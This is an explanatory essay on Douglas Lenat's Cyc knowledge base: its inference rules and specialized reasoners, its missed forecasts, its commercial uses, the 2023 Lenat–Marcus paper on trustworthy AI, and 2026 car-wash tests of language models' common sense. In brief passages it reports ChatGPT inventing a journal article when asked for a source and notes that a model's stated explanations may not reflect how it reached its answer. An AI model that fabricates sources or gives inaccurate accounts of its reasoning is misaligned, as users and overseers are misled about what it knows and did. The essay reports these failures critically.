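In logic, the first rule is:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies", so the formula states that every person loves each of their children. The description of the situation uses p for the person, d for the daughter and e for the event of her walking. It expresses "first" by stating that there is no earlier event in which d walked. The argument then runs as follows:

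| What the step uses | What follows |
|---|---|
| Rules 6 and 1 | People love their daughters |
| That result, and d being p's daughter | p loves d |
| Rule 4, and the absence of any earlier walk | d has achieved something important |
| Rule 5, and p seeing e | p knows what d has done |
| Rule 2 | p is happy |
| Rule 3 | p is smiling |

A program usually proves that p is smiling by contradiction. It adds the statement that p is not smiling and combines statements until two of them conflict. Since it takes all the others as true, the added one must be false. The steps also serve as the explanation if a user asks why.

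The logic is sound, but the rules are only defaults, so the result is an argument, not a proof. Lenat and Marcus call the conclusion "extremely likely", which is too strong for a long chain. If each of the six rules independently held 95% of the time, all six would hold together only 74% of the time. Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps, which would hold only 37% of the time even if each step were 99% reliable. Looking for counterarguments can catch some of these errors, but only if someone has entered the knowledge those counterarguments depend on.

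### More than a thousand specialized reasoners

A general theorem prover could in principle work directly on CycL, but it is too slow to be practical with millions of statements in such an expressive language. Most builders of symbolic AI systems gain speed by using a simpler language. Lenat instead kept CycL for recording knowledge and stored extra copies of the statements in other formats, each suited to a fast, specialized reasoner.

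For example, a theorem prover asked whether Austin is in the Milky Way might have to work through dozens of statements about what is located in what. One of Cyc's reasoners works out all such chains of locations in advance and can look up the answer in one step. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem does so, and then all of them try what remains, until they solve the problem or run out of time. When Cyc's answers in a new application were right but slow, the staff showed its reasoning to experts, asked how they avoided such laborious steps, and often turned what they learned into a new reasoner.

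The general theorem prover remained as a last resort. Then Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row, over decades, had reached it and timed out. His team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc can therefore miss conclusions that follow from its own statements, a limitation Lenat had already accepted by 1995.

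This history fits poorly with Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's 1991 position that intelligence depends on knowledge and needs no sophisticated new control structure. The reasoners could count as knowledge about how to solve problems, but people had to write more than a thousand of them, and Cyc would have been useless without them.

### Forecasts and results

| Year | Forecast or reported total | Statements or rules | Person-years | Cost |
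|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Forecast for the whole project | At least 250,000 | At least 1,000 | – |
| 1995 | Reported | About 1 million | About 100 | – |
| 2002 | Reported | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million |
| 2016 | Reported | 15 million | – | – |
| 2023 | Reported | Tens of millions | About 2,000 | About $200 million (Liu's figure) |

The figures for 2002 are from Stanford Magazine, and the one for 2016 is from WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). Nearly all of them originally came from Lenat or his company, and they are not very consistent. Cycorp's website, for example, puts spending in the first decade alone at $100 million.

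Lenat's 1986 estimate of the labor was off by about a factor of two, which is good for a project of this kind. His estimate of the number of rules was far too low. By 1995 Cyc had four times that number and was still unfinished.

Lenat was most wrong about what would happen once people had entered enough knowledge by hand. He compared the work to priming a pump, and expected that a million or so handwritten statements would let Cyc begin learning by reading in the mid-1990s. In 1995, he wrote that his hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years were "very high". By Liu's account, he predicted in 2001 that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help, and that by about 2011 it would have learned everything humanity knows and would then do experiments to find out more. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge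 Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of "the doneness of Cyc". But in 2023 the staff still checked every statement by hand before entering it, and Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's understanding of ordinary language was often not good enough.

Data entry did get faster. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year and Liu's total of 30 million statements, each statement took about 48 minutes of labor up to 2002 and about six minutes after that. Liu, who finds a similar drop in cost, says that Cyc's existing knowledge may have helped, but also that the later statements may have been easier. Encoding a company's written rules takes less effort than working out what everybody knows about statues. In either case, Cyc was still far from a program that learns by itself.

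### Did Cyc have common sense?

Vaughan Pratt was one of the few outsiders to question Cyc directly, in a short session in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that Cyc contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. A short test of an early version can't show what Cyc could do later, but such a gap after ten years of work suggests that the engineers had no reliable way to tell which basic facts were missing.

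The same article reports that Cycorp "easily won" a Defense Department competition for intelligent databases in 1998. It does not name the other entrants or describe the scoring, so the win is weak evidence that Cyc had common sense.

Cyc's customers have included the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, the bank Goldman Sachs, which used it to monitor its computer systems, and the National Security Agency, which used it to look for terrorist threats in communications data. The best evidence of its usefulness comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc helped researchers find patients for studies of heart surgery. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and Cyc was meant to list the patients and show why they matched. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the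 assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in the knowledge base. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful in a specialized field, but the figure is Lenat's own, and he did not compare Cyc with a system built only for the clinic.

Cycorp also built a Terrorism Knowledge Base for the US government between 2004 and 2008, with more than 200,000 assertions about terrorists, groups and attacks. According to a 2003 press report that Liu quotes, Cyc had already generated a warning that terrorists might send anthrax through the mail, six months before someone did. The same report describes a Cyc scenario in which a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives attack the Hoover Dam.

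In 2002 Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc with about 60,000 assertions, which gave outsiders a chance to judge the system for themselves. Lenat hoped the public would use it and add to it. The last release, in 2012, had about two million assertions, mostly simple classifications. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 because people were mistaking it for the full system. Liu searched for applications of the version Cycorp had offered to web developers and found none.

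Cycorp never published a score for Cyc on a public benchmark. An obvious candidate was the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences like the one about the horse and the barn. Cyc's engineers had collected knowledge from such sentences, and Lenat described the challenge as a test of real understanding. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who were sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. The paper Marcus wrote with Lenat eight years later contains worked examples but no test results. Wolfram fully agreed with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge, but he never managed to use Cyc.

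Liu concludes that Cyc failed. It did not become a general intelligence or learn on its own, and its known commercial uses relied on the standard methods of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field), much like the products of IBM and Oracle. Liu also found that most of Cycorp's papers were about getting knowledge into Cyc and few were about using it. Some self-identified former employees wrote in an online discussion that programmers often wrote special code to produce answers that Lenat thought Cyc had derived from general principles. Liu calls these comments unverified, and they should carry little weight.

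The rest of the case is strong because it judges Cyc by Lenat's own predictions. The case is weaker on whether the knowledge base contains a useful amount of common sense, since Cycorp's secrecy would hide success as well as failure. But Cycorp had strong commercial reasons to publish a good result, so its silence is evidence against Cyc.

Cyc's defenders point to its influence. R. V. Guha, who worked on it in its early years and later became a senior engineer at Google, argues in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) that most people's lives have been touched by techniques with roots in Cyc, including ways to reason at scale, represent context and organize hierarchies. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. He also quotes Muktha Ananda, a director at Google, who credited Cyc with inspiring her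 work on knowledge graphs, which are networks of simple facts that link one thing to another, such as a city to its country.

These tributes were written after Lenat's death, but by people who built related systems, and ideas from Cyc could be useful even if Cyc itself never learned to read. Companies now run knowledge bases with billions of facts, many times more than Cyc has. Cyc's influence on knowledge graphs is a little ironic, though, because they resemble the simple records that Lenat gave up in the 1980s because those records could not express enough of what people say.

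## Lenat's last argument: what would make language models trustworthy

In the fall of 2022, as ChatGPT was becoming famous, Lenat and Gary Marcus began a paper on what younger researchers could learn from Cyc. Marcus wanted to record why Cyc had worked when it did, why it had failed when it did, and what Lenat wished he had done differently. The draft grew to nearly 40,000 words, part science and part oral history. Then a cancer that had first appeared in 2021 came back. Lenat wrote a much shorter paper, based partly on the draft, and in July 2023 he urged Marcus to help him finish it. It came out on July 31. Lenat died in Austin on August 31, at 72, of bile duct cancer, according to Dignity Memorial's obituary. He and Marcus never finished the long draft, and the short paper has little about Cyc's failures.

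### Lenat's earlier views on trust and risk

Lenat traced his concern with trust to around 1981, when doctors diagnosed his baby daughter with meningitis but could not explain to her parents why they thought so. Ted Shortliffe, a colleague at Stanford, had built MYCIN, a program that used rules to diagnose infections. It reached the same diagnosis and recommended the same treatment, but it could also show every step of its reasoning. Lenat told this story in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat* (2021) and said the explanation "made all the difference in the world". The explanation gave the parents a reason to accept a diagnosis the doctors had already made. Lenat's later argument relies on explanations both catching errors and justifying belief, and this story is evidence only for the second benefit.

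Lenat told Fridman that being right 90% of the time is wonderful for a search engine, but that even a 1% error rate is too high for a sick child or for 10,000 hours of driving. His tests of intelligence included how many times in a row a system could answer "why?" and whether it avoided mistakes that no person would make. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson failed the second test when it answered "Ronald Reagan" to a question about a 16th-century Italian politician.

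In *NOT GOOD AS GOLD*, an undated Forbes column, Lenat compared the AI of the day to a person with no working left brain hemisphere, whom nobody would trust with their savings or with missile defense. He thought a crisis was coming but called it avoidable, and he mocked the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as fear-mongering. The danger he saw was incompetence, with too much authority given to systems that understood too little.

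He had much less to say about capable systems with the wrong aims. He told Fridman that designers could build in motives such as obeying users and making people happy, and he disagreed when Fridman said that parts of ethics were too messy to encode. But a user's orders can make other people unhappy, and Lenat did not explain which motive should take priority. He also expected people to realize, soon after building general AIs, that the AIs deserve the same freedoms as human beings, which is hard to reconcile with building them to obey.

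### The argument of the 2023 paper

Lenat and Marcus argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers train language models to produce plausible text, which is not always correct.
2. Where errors are costly, people should trust an AI only if it has explicit knowledge and they can audit its reasoning.
3. Language models lack these things. Cyc has them, but lacks the models' breadth, fluency and speed.
4. A trustworthy general AI must therefore combine the two approaches.

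Their examples of failure date from ChatGPT's first months. When a doctor asked for its source, it invented a journal article. It told the authors that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies.

"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" lists sixteen things a trustworthy general AI needs. Four are kinds of reasoning, such as deduction and analogy. Five concern what the AI can express and weigh, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, rules with exceptions, and arguments for and against an answer. Three are practical: enough speed, enough knowledge, and enough skill with language and the physical world for the task. Another is the ability to model what other people know and want. The remaining three, which bear most directly on trust, are explanation, knowledge of its own limits, and explicit ethics.

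A system that can explain itself should be able to justify any answer, then justify the justification, and so on down to first principles or facts it takes as given. It should also know the source of each fact and rule it used. A patient could then ask which study supports an operation and check that the study exists. Lenat and Marcus admit that people rarely hold each other to this standard, though science and serious medical decisions call for it.

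A trustworthy system should accurately judge what it knows and which tasks it does well, so that it does not offer a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer. Partway through a problem, it should notice when an approach is going badly and consider another. It should be able to explain why it has revised an earlier answer, work out in advance what evidence would make it revise its current one, and watch for that evidence.

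Ethics is the most ambitious of the three. The system should follow core principles, such as not lying and not causing harm, but these conflict, as when a doctor has to hurt a patient to put a dislocated shoulder back. People will also never fully agree on the principles, so Lenat and Marcus would store them as Cyc does other disputed matters, in contexts that inherit from more general ones and revise them. One of the few rules that should never change is that everyone the system affects can inspect its current ethics. This is a good rule, but people also need to know that the system follows the principles they read. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc has engineering solutions for all sixteen requirements, but they give no example of it settling an ethical conflict.

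### Five ways to join Cyc and a language model

Lenat and Marcus first propose using Cyc to catch a language model's false statements. Each system could challenge the other's output, which would expose unsupported claims.

Cyc could also supply training data. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, because everyone knows it, so the sentence may never appear in the internet text a model is trained on. Cyc could derive millions or billions of such statements. If Cyc could interpret English better, it could also remove falsehoods from the rest of the training text.

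A language model could also help Cyc by drafting new statements for it. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to translate into CycL a question about whether the listener had touched something blue in the French capital on September 25, 2022. The translation had nothing to stand for the listener, used several wrong terms, and made the date the thing that touched the blue object. It looked impressive at first because it did include a blue object, a location in Paris, and the correct date.

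Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair a language model's draft translations from English into CycL more easily than it could translate the English from scratch. They also saw a way to improve the drafts by training the model on Cyc's own statements, which Cyc can already turn into stilted English. The model would translate that English back into CycL, and its translation could be checked against the original statement. This is the cleverest idea in the paper, because it gets millions of worked examples from statements that people have already written. However, the model would practice on Cyc's English, which is much tidier than the English people write.

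The fourth proposal is for Cyc to follow a conversation, work out what the latest statements imply, and pass its conclusions to the model. The last is for Cyc to supply explanations, which the paper illustrates with a project Cycorp carried out with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical methods could search hospital databases of patients' genes and illnesses for mutations that tended to occur with a disease, but many of these links were coincidences. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it. In one case, a mutation altered a protein, the protein affected a chemical reaction, and some ten steps later the patient's bones weakened early in life.

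Lenat told Fridman that such a chain deserves no more trust than the original correlation unless it passes a further test. The chain here implied that patients should have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could look up in the same database. If the levels were normal, the explanation was probably wrong. This is sound scientific method and the paper's best example of what Lenat wanted. But neither the paper nor the interview gives the number of links Cyc examined or the number that held up.

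The project also involved no language model. The correlations came from a database, so Cyc did not have to interpret ordinary English. Most of the other proposals need reliable translation between English and CycL, which GPT-3 got wrong and Cyc had never done well. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that its English is certainly worse than ChatGPT's, and that it is often too slow. Two years earlier, Lenat had told Fridman that Cyc was nearly ready to learn by itself, though he could not say whether 2% or 99% of the work remained.

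### Do language models have common sense now?

The claim that developers train models only to be plausible is partly out of date. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which lets them reward correctness directly. Everyday common sense is harder to check automatically, and models still make odd mistakes about it.

A question that spread from the social network Mastodon in early 2026 has become a popular test. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all answered "walk". *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) reports the same answer from Gemini and DeepSeek. One of them added that the only reason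 to drive would be difficulty walking.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigates the cause by changing the question one part at a time. Six of the seven models were right on only 9 of 108 prompts combined, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 16 of 18. Hiding or changing the distance moved every model toward "drive". Changing the goal, which is what makes the car necessary, had smaller and less consistent effects. The models' preference for walking changed with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for a trip to a coffee shop, but it was weaker for the car wash. So the models did take the need for the car into account, but they weighed it against the distance when that need alone should have decided the answer.

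*BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, reports average accuracy of 40% on questions with a hidden physical condition of this kind. It concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. This supports Lenat and Marcus's complaint about reliability but counts against one of their remedies. If a model can already state that a car wash requires a car, adding another billion obvious statements to its training data may not help much. A separate program that checks whether a plan's conditions hold would address the problem more directly.

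People also get this question wrong. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a software company's own comparison, 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive". People did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the other five did at least as well as people without any hand-written rules. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* describes a system that answered correctly because of material added to the prompt, while models given only the question answered "walk". These results show that models' common sense was unreliable well into 2026, but not that only formal logic can fix it.

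### Are explanations enough?

Lenat and Marcus are right that Cyc's explanation is a record of the steps that produced its answer, while a language model's explanation is more text, produced in the same way as the answer, with no guarantee that it describes how the model reached that answer. How much this difference matters in practice depends on how often the stated reasons match the real causes. A method like the one in *The Model Says Walk* could help measure that by changing a supposed reason and seeing whether the answer changes.

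In the car-wash case, the chatbots' stated reason seems to match what drives the answers. They recommend walking because the distance is short, and distance affected the answers in the experiments. But those experiments did not examine stated reasons, so this match is not evidence that models' explanations are accurate in general. The explanation is also little help to the user, because it leaves out the fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

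Cyc's records have a similar weakness, because they list the rules Cyc used but not the ones it lacked. An auditor who read its argument that a melted bronze statue was still a statue would have found nothing wrong with any step.

There are also grounds for trust other than auditing. Lenat and Marcus accept in a footnote that people can rely on calculators, which don't explain their answers, because they understand what calculators are good for. A long record of measured accuracy could similarly justify relying on a language model for a well-defined task. The case for auditing is strongest in unusual situations, where no such record exists, and Lenat worried most about those.

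### Wolfram's objection and Marcus's reply

Wolfram doubts that common sense needs built-in logic. He thinks language models discovered logic much as Aristotle did, by finding patterns in what people say, and learned common sense the same way. He suspects that they could now generate many of the statements Cyc's staff wrote by hand.

Lenat admired the Winograd schema challenge, the pronoun test, and in 2019 he offered to team up with Wolfram to beat it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, observe that programs now do well on it without the explicit common sense it was supposed to test, a result that favors Wolfram. But Wolfram also grants that language models may be far less efficient than a symbolic system, and perhaps less reliable. Reliability is the point of Lenat's last argument, so Wolfram's objection weakens the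 case for Cyc as a way of acquiring common sense more than the case for checking a model's work with logic.

Marcus took the other side in the tribute he published just after Lenat's death. He called Cyc neither a success nor a failure, and did not expect it to replace language models. But he insisted that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", in some way other than Lenat's. His evidence was that a model's answer to the same question can be right or wrong depending on the day or the wording. In Opper's test, GPT-5 was similarly inconsistent, answering one identically worded question correctly in seven of ten tries.

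Marcus added that whenever developers patch one failure, others like it will turn up. That has been true so far, but no amount of progress could disprove the claim as stated. A better test would set an acceptable error rate in advance, then compare models with people on questions new to both.

### Proof checkers and a successor to Cyc

The hybrid idea has worked best in mathematics. Language models now write proofs in Lean, a language with a built-in checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The model can guess freely because Lean rejects the bad guesses, and anyone can check the finished proof again. This is very close to Lenat and Marcus's first proposal.

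None of this uses hand-written common sense. Mathematicians did write much of Lean's library by hand, but it consists of exact definitions and theorems, whereas Cyc's rules are true only by default. Lean's success is good evidence for pairing a learned system with a formal one where the rules are exact. It is much weaker evidence for using the same approach in common-sense reasoning about a smiling parent or a wet horse. A model can also misstate a conjecture when translating it into Lean's language, and Lean may then verify a correct proof of the wrong statement.

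Some companies are trying a similar approach on ordinary documents. Chaudhri and colleagues describe systems, such as one from Amazon, in which a language model turns documents into formal rules and a reasoning program checks claims against them. People still have to review the rules.

Chaudhri and colleagues want to build a new shared store of knowledge, an idea that came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers. People could inspect every entry and see its source, and engineers could install a module of knowledge as easily as a software library. Language models would draft entries, help experts put what they know into words, and make it easier for newcomers to contribute. The group considers Lean a possible language for the store but thinks people without training in logic would find it hard to use.

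Chaudhri and colleagues take Cyc as both a model and a warning. In 1995 Lenat wrote that nobody knew whether Cyc was necessary and that experience would settle the question. They think it is still unsettled, though they acknowledge great progress without Cyc on many of the tasks it was meant for, including translation and understanding speech. They blame Cyc's restrictive license for keeping it out of other people's systems, so they want theirs to be open and run by a nonprofit foundation. Lenat's experience with OpenCyc supports this view. He told Fridman that he had released it to make researchers want the other 90% of Cyc, but they made do with the free part.

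Many members of the group have spent their careers on formal knowledge, so their agreement that AI needs more of it is not strong evidence. An open store of knowledge could provide better evidence, because anyone could test a language model with and without access to it and compare the number of mistakes. Researchers needed Cycorp's agreement to use the whole of Cyc.
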